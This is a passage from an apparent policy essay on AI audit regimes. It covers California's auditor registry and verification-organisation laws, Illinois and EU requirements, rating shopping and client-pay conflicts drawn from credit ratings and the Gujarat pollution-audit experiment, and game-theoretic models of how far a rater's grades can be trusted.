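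A user who knows an audit's level can at least discount the result if the audit was shallow. The scope of an audit matters as well as its depth. The audit firm for AIUC-1 sees more than most outside testers do, but only of the agent that the developer submitted. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a whole company from one component, a mistake that is easy to make when a certificate covers a single agent.

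They also want every audit finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions no longer apply, because a model change can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks. By that standard, even quarterly retesting leaves long gaps.

Some of the proposal's contributors would benefit from a larger market for audits. They include two people from AIUC and several from METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate models for AI companies. This is a reason to be a little more sceptical of the claim that leading companies should buy deeper audits soon, but it doesn't make the levels a bad idea.

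### California regulates the auditors

On 9 September 2026 California enacted two laws about who may assess AI. Neither requires a developer to undergo an assessment.

Under AB 1405, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency will run a public registry of AI auditors. Only registered auditors will be allowed to sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", which means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. This definition is narrower than Mondaq's description of registration as mandatory for all AI auditors. It doesn't seem to cover public leaderboards, or voluntary certificates such as AIUC-1 unless they also assess compliance with a state law.

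An auditor might check compliance with SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The developer writes that framework, so it largely writes the criteria for its own audit. If it worries about failing, it can do more safety work or promise less, and promising less is easier.

AB 1405 is stricter about the auditor's independence. A registered auditor may not take on an audit if it has a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement, though an ordinary fee doesn't count. It also may not assess a system or control that it helped to design. This rule could be a problem for a covered audit that worked like AIUC-1, where AIUC helps a developer close gaps and then judges the result.

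The act also bars people from auditing work they were materially responsible for at the developer during the previous 12 months. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with the developer while they are auditing it, but they may accept one the day after they finish. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait a year. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period both for people moving from a developer to an auditor and for those moving from an auditor to a developer.

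The auditor must report any deficiencies it found, what it did not assess, and where it lacked access or evidence. Like an assurance level, the last disclosure helps readers judge how far to trust the conclusions. But the act does not require the auditor to give the report to anyone except the developer, or require anyone to publish it, which makes rating shopping possible.

An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, after a chance to correct or contest the violation, and the agency can refer it to the state's Attorney General. The act sets no fines of its own, but it lets anyone report misconduct and protects audit firm employees who do. For licensed accountants, the state accountancy board investigates instead of the agency.

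The second law, SB 813, creates the voluntary tier of independent verification organisations (IVOs). An applicant must show that it can assess the risks of AI systems and must propose the benchmarks and methods it will use, according to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The state therefore approves the rater but lets it set most of the rating rule. This makes sense for a technology that changes faster than legislation, but two IVOs could apply quite different standards, and a developer could choose the easier one.

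The agency must publish its criteria for choosing IVOs and consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. So the companies that IVOs will assess have some say in who becomes an IVO. These companies may also pay IVOs for the assessment at market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a pass, but an IVO may still hope that passing a company will get it hired again.

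An IVO can lose its designation for conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records, weak cybersecurity or failure to follow appropriate standards. How much this penalty matters to an IVO depends on how valuable the designation is. No developer currently needs an IVO, so losing the designation might do an auditor little harm beyond embarrassment.

### When the California rules take effect

Nine days after the laws were enacted, Governor Gavin Newsom brought some of the deadlines forward through the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

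| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline under the order |
|---|---|---|
| State publishes its criteria for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| State opens the registry of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban on covered audits by unregistered auditors | 1 January 2029 | No change |

Mondaq gives two dates for the registry, May and December 2027. The order's date is December.

For about a year, auditors will be able to register but won't have to. The independence rules bind only registered auditors, so during that year a developer could still hire an auditor that doesn't follow them. Careful auditors have a reason to register early if customers know how registered and unregistered auditors differ. The state must post a notice that registration isn't an endorsement, which is accurate but may make the difference harder to explain.

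### What an audit is worth in court

SB 813 originally offered developers a much bigger reward. In an early version, a developer could defend against liability for an injury by showing that its model had a certificate at the time. A later version replaced this defence with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. The legislature then dropped the presumption too. Under the final law, the fact that an audit was performed to a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

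Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor but says the exact meaning of the wording is unclear. The wording refers to having an audit, not passing one. If the auditor listed a dangerous flaw and the developer ignored it, the report might well help the other side. A careful developer has less to fear from this than a careless one, but a careless developer can avoid being audited.

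A stronger legal reward would be more powerful but would also make a lenient auditor more dangerous. Suppose a developer expects to pay 10 in damages if it skips safety work and 5 if it does the work, which costs 4. Without an audit law, it does the work, because 5 plus 4 is less than 10. The table gives its total cost when a pass also reduces damages, assuming audits are free. A strict auditor passes only developers that have done the work, while a lenient one passes everyone.

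| Effect of a pass on damages | Strict auditor: skip the work / do it | Lenient auditor: skip the work / do it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 / 9 | 10 / 9 |
| A tenth lower | 10 / 8.5 | 9 / 8.5 |
| Half as much | 10 / 6.5 | 5 / 6.5 |
| No damages at all | 10 / 4 | 0 / 4 |

With a strict auditor, a bigger reduction in damages makes the work more attractive. With a lenient one, cutting damages by a tenth makes little difference, but halving them makes it cheaper to skip the work. In that case the law makes things worse, because the developer was willing to do the work before the law existed and now has no reason to.

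In the earlier example, a worthless certificate lost its value once users stopped paying for it, but legal protection can outlast users' trust. If the legislature requires judges to presume that a certified developer took care, the presumption holds until someone disproves it in court or changes the law, even if every customer knows that the auditor passes everyone. California's weak clause offers developers little protection, but it also limits the damage a bad auditor can do. That seems a sensible place to start for a state that has not yet designated any IVOs.

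### Plans to make audits compulsory in California

Newsom may want to move beyond the current arrangement soon. His September order asked for advice on placing IVOs inside AI companies' laboratories and on requiring companies to have their safety frameworks and risk assessments independently verified. The verification would use standards that an IVO considered adequate.

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the resulting recommendations, which came out on 18 November. They call for compulsory independent testing during training, development and deployment, and for the state to set baseline standards for every AI company. With the state setting the criteria, a developer could no longer make its audit easier by writing a weaker framework, and IVOs would have less room to compete by being lenient. The state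 would have to keep its standards up to date, a job that SB 813 largely leaves to IVOs.

The experts who advised on the report also want the state to license IVOs and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Losing a licence looks like a mild penalty under the voluntary scheme, but it would put an auditor out of that business if developers had to hire a licensed IVO.

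All this is still a proposal. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, would decide whether to sign them.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act goes further than California law by requiring yearly audits and redacted public reports for the largest developers from 2028. The statute sets the criteria, but the term "substantial compliance" leaves the auditor some discretion.

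A compulsory audit doesn't need to reward developers for taking part, because they can't decline. It also changes what happens to developers that do badly. Suppose users would pay 10 for a model they knew was safe, 0 for one they knew was unsafe, and 5 for an unaudited one, because they think about half of those are safe. Making a model safe costs 6.

If audits are voluntary, an unsafe developer can skip the audit and collect 5. Doing the safety work and passing an audit would bring it 10, a gain of 5 that doesn't cover the cost of 6. If every developer has to publish an audit, an unsafe one can no longer blend in with other unaudited developers, so it gets 0. The safety work now gains it 10, which is more than the cost, so it does the work even though the audit itself hasn't changed.

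This works only if users can learn something from the published report. If the report were heavily redacted, or the auditor read "substantial compliance" generously, users would again be unable to tell unsafe developers from the rest. The developer can still look for a generous auditor, since it commissions the audit itself. A bare statement of compliance also doesn't show when a developer has done more than the law requires, though the details in the report could if enough of them are left unredacted.

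Other American governments have done less. A Virginia law from 2026 only orders a study, and the federal Great American AI Act is still a draft. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and many voters want action on AI. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, find it unclear what form that action will take and think the states may move faster.

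### Market access in the European Union

The EU's AI Act offers the largest reward, which is market access. A "high-risk" system can't legally go on sale in the EU until it has gone through a conformity assessment. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, and AI safety components in products such as machinery and medical devices.

For most uses on the Act's list, including hiring and credit, the developer checks its own system against the legal requirements, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. This is a first-party audit with legal consequences. A notified body gets involved mainly in two situations. One is when AI is part of a product that already needs outside approval, as many medical devices do. The other is when the developer of a biometric system, such as face recognition, hasn't fully applied the official European standards or chooses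 an outside assessment anyway. General-purpose models, the kind that most public safety indexes rate, have separate rules and don't need a conformity assessment.

None of these high-risk duties apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission had proposed a delay partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The theory supports that reasoning, since developers can't design a system to meet unfinished criteria. But a delay also gives developers a reason to wait in case another follows.

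Market access can motivate a developer even if its customers don't care about the harm. Suppose a developer would make a profit of 50 from European sales, and meeting the requirements costs 20. A certificate that raised its profit by 10 wouldn't persuade it to do the work, but the threat of losing the whole market would. An employer might not pay extra for hiring software that treats rejected applicants fairly, and the Act's incentive doesn't depend on it doing so. But a developer with only 15 to gain in Europe will stay away, even if its product is useful.

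A lenient pass in this example is worth 50 to the developer, and that much money also puts pressure on the assessor. The Act therefore restricts how a developer can use notified bodies. A developer applying to one must declare that it hasn't lodged the same application with another, and notified bodies must tell each other about certain approvals they refuse or withdraw. Both rules make rating shopping harder, and California's two acts contain nothing similar. A notified body can't assess a system that it helped design or worked on as a consultant. It generally has to carry liability insurance, and the government that designated it can suspend or withdraw the designation.

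These safeguards don't apply to the many systems that developers assess themselves. Such a developer gains market access by signing its own declaration, and the main check is a national authority that may inspect the system after it goes on sale. If inspections are rare, the developer's incentives are much like those under a shallow audit. The developer can skip the work, sign anyway and expect to keep most of the 50.

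## Who pays and who chooses the rater

A developer that hires an outside assessor usually chooses and pays that assessor. This can distort ratings in three ways. The rater may depart from its rating rule for fear of losing the client. The developer may collect several honest ratings and publish only the best. Or the rater may sell an inflated grade because enough users will believe it. A measure that prevents one of these may not prevent the others.

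### Fear of losing a client

Suppose all of a rater's clients are worth the same to it, and one of them submits a model that misses the pass mark. If the rater fails the model, that client leaves. If it passes the model, there is a 10% chance that this is discovered and every client leaves. A rater with 20 other clients keeps 20 by failing the model and 18.9 on average by passing it, so it does better to fail the model. A rater with only four other clients keeps 4 by failing the model and 4.5 on average by passing it, so it does better to pass the model.

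*AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) reviews the usual argument for trusting auditors whose clients pay them, which is that an auditor stands to lose more in reputation than it could gain from one client's misconduct. Critics answer that this fails when one client supplies too much of the auditor's income, or when outsiders can't tell a bad audit from a good one. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so a rater that specialises in them probably depends heavily on each client. The large accounting firms now offering AI audits depend less on any single AI company, though they may hope to sell it consulting as well.

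### Shopping among honest raters

The economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed in a 2009 model that rating shopping works even if every rater applies its rule perfectly. According to *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010), raters in that model truthfully report what they find, and noisier findings give sellers more opportunity to shop.

Suppose a model's true safety score is 76 and the pass mark is 80. Each rating equals the true score plus a random error, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 and independent across raters. A single rating averages 76 and reaches the pass mark 16% of the time. If the developer buys three ratings and publishes the highest, the published score averages 79.4 and passes 40% of the time. If the standard deviation were 8, the highest of three would average 82.8, above the pass mark.

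Users who knew that the developer had bought three ratings could subtract the expected inflation. Seeing all three scores would help them more, because the average of three has a standard error of only 2.3. Extra raters therefore improve users' information if the developer has to publish every result, but can mislead users if it doesn't.

Compulsory publication does not prevent what Bolton and colleagues call implicit shopping, in which a developer works out in advance which rater is likely to be generous and applies only to that one. Publishing rating rules makes this easier, since the developer can run the public tests itself before it applies. A rater's commitment to its own rule does not reduce this problem.

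### Users who take grades at face value

In Bolton and colleagues' model, some investors understand the agency's conflict of interest and others trust its ratings. Investors can trust ratings without being foolish. A pension fund manager whose pay barely depends on investment performance has little reason to spend weeks checking a rating, and some regulations require managers to buy only highly rated products.

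In a simplified AI version, a safe system is worth 10 to each user and an unsafe one is worth 0. Half of all systems are safe, so an unrated system sells for 5. If a rater passes everything, sceptical users will still pay only 5, but trusting users will pay 10. The developer has to charge everyone the same price. If 60% of users are trusting, it can charge 10, sell only to them and earn an average of 6 per user. The worthless pass then adds 1 per user, and the rater can charge up to that much for it. If 80% are trusting, the pass adds 3. If fewer than half are, it adds nothing.

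The rater also risks its reputation when it passes an unsafe system. Suppose such a system has a 20% chance of causing a visible accident, after which the rater would lose 10 per user in reputation. The expected loss is then 2 per user. When 60% of users are trusting, the rater can charge at most 1 for a worthless pass, so it stays honest, but when 80% are trusting, it inflates its grades. If the chance of a visible accident drops to 5%, the expected loss is only 0.5, and inflating grades is profitable even when 60% of users are trusting.

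This is why Bolton and colleagues expect more rating inflation in booms, when more buyers are trusting and fewer failures come to light. Better testing technology doesn't necessarily reduce this inflation, because it makes an inflated rating more persuasive as well as more likely to be exposed.

Competition often makes matters worse in their model. A second agency gives the seller another chance at a good rating, though it could also give investors more information. They cite a 2009 study by Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, which found that the quality of corporate bond ratings fell as the agency Fitch became a stronger competitor. But the effect depends on the market. In an earlier model by the same three economists, competition leads banks to mislead customers less when advising them on the banks' own products.

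One remedy is to charge issuers up front, whatever the rating turns out to be. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three main credit rating agencies to do this. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, but issuers can still shop for a favorable one, so they also want every rating published. They warn that an agency paid in advance may put less effort into getting the rating right, and suggest that someone may need to oversee its methods.

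### Credit ratings before the financial crisis

The best-documented failure of paid ratings involves collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO pools loans and bonds and divides the income into slices. Holders of the senior slices get paid first, so those slices can earn the top rating, AAA, even when much of the pool is risky. Many AAA slices lost that rating in 2008 and 2009.

Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, obtained data that one of the three big agencies used to rate 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, and compared the agency's ratings with the results of its own model. On average, the share of a CDO that the agency rated AAA was 12.1 percentage points larger than its model implied, and 84% of the adjustments were upward.

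The agency's adjustments favored the weakest deals most. Among the fifth of CDOs with the lowest model results, 42.6% of the value would have been rated AAA under the model, but the agency rated 69.4% AAA. In the top fifth, the adjustment was close to zero. Griffin and Tang found that experienced managers, insurance or other protections could not explain the differences. CDOs with larger adjustments were also later downgraded more severely, a result that Griffin and Tang repeat in the version published in 2012.

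Banks that put CDOs together had free access to the rating agencies' modeling software, so they often knew the likely result before asking for a rating. If a bank and an agency couldn't agree, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and use another agency.

The figures show that the agency departed from its model, and the later downgrades suggest that the departures made the ratings less accurate. Neither shows why the agency departed from the model. American regulators reviewed more than two million of the agencies' emails and found little beyond a few embarrassing remarks.

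*Rating Shopping or Catering?* helps distinguish two of the explanations. If banks mainly shopped among honest agencies, a single rating on a CDO would be a warning sign, because the other agency may have been less generous. But the paper found that AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. It also found that agencies raised their ratings when their competitor's assumptions were more lenient. That looks more like agencies matching each other's leniency to keep business, although the paper cites other research that found signs of shopping.

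A 2011 study by Günter Strobl and Han Xia provides more direct evidence on fear of losing clients. It compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers pay and one that investors pay. The two agencies' ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

### The Gujarat experiment

In all these studies, researchers had to infer what the raters should have reported. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues could measure it and also change how auditors got work and were paid.

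Since 1996 Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to commission a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visited each plant in three seasons and measured pollutants in its air and water, and the report went to the state regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor. The safeguards were strict on paper. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports.

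An honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying only 24,000 on average, so some auditors were apparently saving money by not taking the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and ran for two years, 2009 and 2010. Roughly half the plants, picked at random, had to use a reformed system with four parts:

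1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool of money raised for the study, instead of the plant, paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Technical staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat tests. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

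Towards the end, the researchers also retested plants under the ordinary system, without telling the auditors in advance. The table compares the two systems. "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Airborne particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
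| Airborne particle readings just below the limit, according to repeat tests | 19% | 14% |

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the repeat tests exceeded it. Auditors seem to have invented readings low enough to pass and high enough to look plausible. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some dishonesty remained, since auditors still reported far more readings just below the limit than the repeat tests found.

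About six months after the last audit visits, plants in the reformed system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the others. The reduction was mostly in water pollution, with no clear effect on air pollution, and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

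The regulator's behaviour probably explains this. It reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for extreme violations, so a plant moderately over the limit risked little by reporting honestly. Plants that exceeded a limit by less than half faced these penalties in under 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit.

### Which parts of the reform worked

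The randomised comparison shows the combined effect of the reform's four parts, because every plant in the reformed system got all four. So the experiment can't prove by itself that someone other than the audited company should choose the auditor, though people sometimes cite it as proof of that.

The separate evidence for paying auditors for accuracy is weaker, because the researchers introduced this pay for all the reformed audits at once. Reported pollution in those audits had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the new pay began. Audits under the ordinary system showed no similar jump. The obvious explanation is that auditors reported more honestly once accuracy affected their income.

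The evidence on the repeat tests is more tentative. Audit firms reported more accurately at plants under the ordinary system when one of their readings had recently been checked, perhaps because they realised that those plants could be checked too.

Nobody knows how much random assignment or the central pool contributed on its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. With a higher fee and no checks, an auditor can pocket the money or share it with the plant. If there are checks but the plant still chooses its auditor, a reputation for leniency still brings in work. And a randomly assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the measurements may still make them up.

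In the experiment, some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at the reformed plants than at the ordinary ones. Because the same firms reported differently depending on who could reward or punish them, the improvement didn't come just from hiring more honest firms or from firms having more money to spend on equipment.

A tentative calculation puts the reform's benefits at $7,300 per plant and its costs at $1,300. But the experiment lasted only two years, and the checkers might have started colluding with the auditors if it had run longer.

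### Paying auditors for what they catch

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) finds that if governments try to improve AI audits by paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, they can end up with nobody willing to do good audits.

In their model, an auditor first decides whether to invest in good tests. AI companies see this choice and then decide whether to develop their systems safely. Good tests cost the auditor 1 and catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, while an auditor that doesn't invest catches none. The model is most interesting when society would gain from safer development and good tests would deter companies from developing unsafely.

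Suppose the government offers an auditor 1.2 for catching a company that cuts corners. If the auditor invests, it deters the companies, finds nothing wrong and loses the 1 it spent. It therefore does better by not investing, and the companies then cut corners because they can see that nobody will notice.

Under the proposed alternative, a "vigilant" payment, every auditor gets 1.2, and the government takes the money back if it discovers that the auditor missed unsafe conduct. The table shows what the auditor earns under each scheme.

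| Auditor's choice | Companies' response | Paid only for catches | Vigilant payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invests in good tests | Develop safely | −1 | 0.2 |
| Doesn't invest | Cut corners | 0 | 0 |

Bova and colleagues simulated 50 auditors and 50 companies that gradually copy whichever strategies earn the most. Practically no auditors invested under bounties, while many but not all did under vigilant payments. A much larger payment leads more auditors to invest, but they then also slow down companies whose work carries little risk.

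The scheme's weak point is that the government may not discover what an auditor missed. The figures in the table apply only if it always does. If it discovers only half of all misses, an auditor that doesn't invest keeps the payment half the time and earns 0.6 on average, more than the 0.2 it would earn by investing. The payment would then have to exceed 2 to make investing worthwhile, or 10 if the government discovers only one miss in ten. Many of the AI failures that people worry about most are rare or hard to see, so the scheme could be very expensive.

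The accuracy pay in Gujarat avoided the trap in a similar way. It rewarded auditors for matching the repeat test, so an auditor could earn the top rate even at a clean plant. The researchers commissioned the repeat tests themselves, so they could detect a bad audit without waiting for a disaster.

The argument against bounties doesn't apply to ordinary bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its own products, because the company wants to know about the flaws and usually faces no punishment when someone finds one. Bova and colleagues' concern would arise if a regulator penalised companies based on what the bounty hunters found.

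### How AI evaluators are funded

Few AI evaluators rely entirely on fees from the companies they assess. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, said in 2025 that it ran on donations and took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it used free model access and computing credits from them. The Future of Life Institute also relies on donations. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, so taxpayers fund it. Arena, the leaderboard company, announced in 2025 that it had raised $100 million from investors, and later began selling evaluations. Gray Swan charges AI companies for private tests and pays for its public ones itself. AIUC earns money from certificates and hopes to earn more from insurance.

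An evaluator that turns down fees can still depend on developers. If it needs a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, the developer can refuse next time, just as a paying client can take its business elsewhere. Computing credits from a developer are also a form of payment. An evaluator funded by donations can at least publish a damning report without losing its income, as long as its donors don't object.

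Other sources of funding also create pressures. Donors may have strong views about AI companies, which could make a rater too harsh instead of too lenient. Investors expect growth, and a leaderboard's most obvious customers are the companies it ranks. A government that hopes to attract AI companies may be reluctant to publish bad news about them. These pressures don't mean that a particular evaluator has given in to them, but a reader who knows only that the developer didn't pay still doesn't know who could influence the result.

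### Why let developers pay at all?

Bova and colleagues note that technical audits of advanced systems are rare, partly because they are expensive and the people who can do them have skills that AI companies also want. Developers have the money to pay for audits and the most immediate reason to do so. A developer that needs an audit before a launch can hire an auditor much faster than a government can create a new budget.

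Payment also makes access easier to arrange. A contract can specify which internal records an auditor may read, how it must protect them and when it will finish. An uninvited outsider may get access only to the public version of the model.

Users are unlikely to pay enough instead. Anyone can read a public rating, so each user has a reason to wait for somebody else to pay for it. A rater could share its findings only with subscribers, but then people who can't afford a subscription wouldn't see them.

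People often cite the Gujarat case as a warning about conflicts of interest, but the case also shows the danger of cheap audits. Even an independent rater is of little use if it can't afford to run the tests.

The evidence against letting developers choose their rater is stronger than the evidence against letting them fund the rating. If a developer pays into a fund and somebody else picks the auditor and sets the fee, the auditor has less reason to please the developer. The Gujarat experiment didn't quite test this arrangement, because its central pool came from research funds rather than a charge on the plants. This probably made little difference to auditors, who got the same fee either way.

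A bigger difference is that Gujarat's audits were compulsory, and a plant that refused one risked closure, whereas many AI assessments are voluntary. A developer that disliked its assigned auditor could decline the assessment, and users might then know less than they would have from a friendly auditor with good access. Taking the choice of auditor away from developers works much better once the law requires an audit, as it will in Illinois from 2028.

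### Where the comparison with credit ratings breaks down

Anyone can test a public AI model, so Artificial Analysis doesn't need a developer to request a rating, and a company can't keep a bad result out of its index by going to another rater. In the credit markets that Bolton and colleagues studied, unsolicited ratings were extremely rare. The comparison with credit ratings is therefore weak for public benchmarks but much closer for audits, because only the developer can give access to its internal records.

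Credit ratings also had legal force. Some investors could hold only highly rated securities, so an issuer could benefit from an inflated rating even if nobody believed it. Most AI ratings don't yet determine access to a market. An inflated AI certificate is therefore worth less, but it will become more valuable if buyers or regulators begin to require one.

In another respect, AI raters may face weaker discipline than credit agencies did. Investors eventually learn whether a bond's rating was right, because the bond either pays or defaults. Someone who gets dangerous advice from an AI system may never report it, and if no dangerous failure happens, nobody can tell whether the model was safe or people were lucky. Langenbucher also contrasts the settled rules of financial markets with the unsettled state of AI. An auditor can defend a generous verdict more easily when experts still disagree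 about what a good test is.

AI developers can often repair a model after a bad finding, which gives them a legitimate reason to work closely with their auditors. But banks could adjust CDOs too, and they rearranged the slices until they got the ratings they wanted. Cooperation between an auditor and a developer makes a model safer only if they fix the problem rather than just change the test result.

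## Models of a rater that may break its own rule

A rater under pressure from a paying client sometimes gives in, and users usually can't tell which grades the pressure has affected. Economists have several models of how much users should believe a pass in this situation. The benchmark in these models is a rater that never gives in.

### A rater that keeps its word but wants adoption

Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) shows how much people can influence others just by choosing in advance what evidence to produce. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) retells the earlier paper's best-known example. A prosecutor who always wants a conviction chooses how to investigate, and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty sees the result.

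A rater that wants users to adopt the models it rates is in the prosecutor's position. Suppose 30% of AI models are safe, and users adopt a model if they think it has at least a 50% chance of being safe. Without a rater, they adopt none. If the rater passes only the safe models, they adopt that 30%.

The rater can do better by passing some unsafe models too. Suppose 30 out of 100 models are safe, and users adopt a model that passes as long as at least half of the passing models are safe. The rater can then pass all 30 safe models and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones, or 3/7 of them, and users will adopt all 60. If the rater passed one more unsafe model, only 30 out of 61 would be safe, and users would stop adopting.

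The rater doesn't deceive users here, since it has published its rule and follows it. But if a safe model benefits users as much as an unsafe one harms them, they gain nothing from the rating, because there are 30 adoptions of each.

The example assumes that users who are exactly undecided adopt. If they didn't, the rater could pass 29 unsafe models instead of 30. Lipnowski and colleagues show that the choices of undecided users make no real difference to what the rater can achieve in almost all models with a finite number of options.

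### What happens when credibility falls

Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, add the possibility that the rater breaks its rule. Their model works like this:

1. The rater announces an official rule.
2. With probability χ, the official rule decides the grade. With probability 1 − χ, the rater can give any grade it likes.
3. Users see the grade and know χ, but they don't know whether the official rule decided this particular grade.

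When the rater is free to choose, it passes everything, because only a pass leads to adoption. Adding a higher grade wouldn't help, since the rater would give that grade to everything too.

Suppose the official rule passes every safe model and a share x of unsafe ones. An unsafe model then passes with probability (1 − χ) + χx. Users still trust a pass if this is no more than 3/7, as before. Solving for x gives

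x ≤ 1 − 4/(7χ).

With full credibility, x can be 3/7. As χ falls, the rater has to announce a stricter rule to compensate for the unsafe models it will pass when it is free to break it.

| Credibility χ | Unsafe models the official rule passes | Unsafe models that actually pass | Share of all models that users adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 29% | 43% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 5% | 43% | 60% |
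| 4/7 (about 0.57) | 0% | 43% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 0% |

At χ = 4/7, the official rule already fails every unsafe model, so it can't get any stricter. If χ falls to 0.5, all 30 safe models and half of the 70 unsafe ones pass. A model that passes then has only a 46% chance of being safe, so users ignore the rating and adoption drops from 60% to zero.

How credible a rater must be depends on how demanding its users are. If a share μ of models is safe and users want at least a probability q that a model is safe, the rater needs a credibility of at least (q − μ)/(q(1 − μ)). When 30% of models are safe, the minimum is 0.57 for users who want a 50% chance of safety, 0.89 for 80% and 0.98 for 95%. A rater that is credible enough for someone choosing a writing assistant may therefore be useless to a hospital.

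Lipnowski and colleagues prove that if the rater benefits at all from commitment, a sudden collapse like this can occur for some starting beliefs and some level of credibility. But such a collapse rarely begins at full credibility, so a rater that is very nearly independent usually loses little.

Nobody seems to have measured χ for an AI rater, but the Gujarat experiment allows a rough estimate for pollution auditors. Ordinary audits passed 93% of plants for airborne particles, although only 41% of repeat tests were within the limit. If every plant within the limit passed, then about 52 of the 59 plants in every 100 that exceeded it also passed, or 88%. If the official rule was to fail all of those plants, the auditors' credibility χ was about 0.12.

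### Why users can gain from a weaker rater

In the 30% example, users lose nothing when trust collapses, because the rating was already worth nothing to them. The rater and the developers of safe models do lose. Lipnowski and colleagues also give an example in which lower credibility makes users better off.

In the paper's example, a government wants a firm to invest and commissions a report from the central bank. The same example can be applied to rating AI models. Suppose half of all models are safe, and a company can deploy a model fully, run a small pilot or leave it alone. The company gains 1 from full deployment if the model is safe and loses 1 if it is not. With a pilot, it gains 0.75 if the model is safe and loses 0.25 if it is not. The company therefore deploys fully if the chance of safety is at least 75%, does nothing if it is below 25%, and runs a pilot in between. The rater values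 a full deployment at 2 and a pilot at 1.

A fully credible rater gives the good grade to three quarters of safe models and a quarter of unsafe ones. The company deploys after a good grade and runs a pilot after a bad one. The company's expected gain is 0.25, the same as it would get by piloting every model without a rating.

If χ is 2/3, that rule no longer persuades the company to deploy, so the rater switches to an official rule that always reports the truth. Even with the interference, a model with a good grade has a 75% chance of being safe, and one with a bad grade is certainly unsafe. The company's expected gain rises to 0.33. If χ falls any further, the company ignores the rating and its expected gain returns to 0.25.

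This isn't a good argument for weak raters. The company gains only because the rater writes its own rule and has to make it stricter to keep the company's trust. If a legislature set a truthful rule and the rater always followed it, the company would gain 0.5, and any loss of credibility would only make the rating less useful.

### The developer's side

The persuasion models take the number of safe models as given, but a rater's credibility also affects whether developers make their models safe. In the earlier example, safety work costs 4 and a trusted pass is worth 10. If the official rule passes only safe models, an unsafe one still passes with probability 1 − χ. Doing the work therefore raises a developer's expected revenue by 10χ, which covers the cost only if χ is at least 0.4.

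This calculation is an illustration, not a published result. It assumes that users pay the full 10 for a pass, which is reasonable only if nearly all models that pass are safe.

Suppose instead that developers' costs of investing in safety range evenly from 0 to 10, and that users pay 10 times the chance that a certified model is safe. When χ falls, fewer developers invest. A larger share of certified models is then unsafe, so users pay less for them, and still fewer developers invest. The share of developers that invests settles at 2 − 1/χ.

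| Credibility χ | Developers that invest if a pass is always worth 10 | Developers that invest if users discount a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 89% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |

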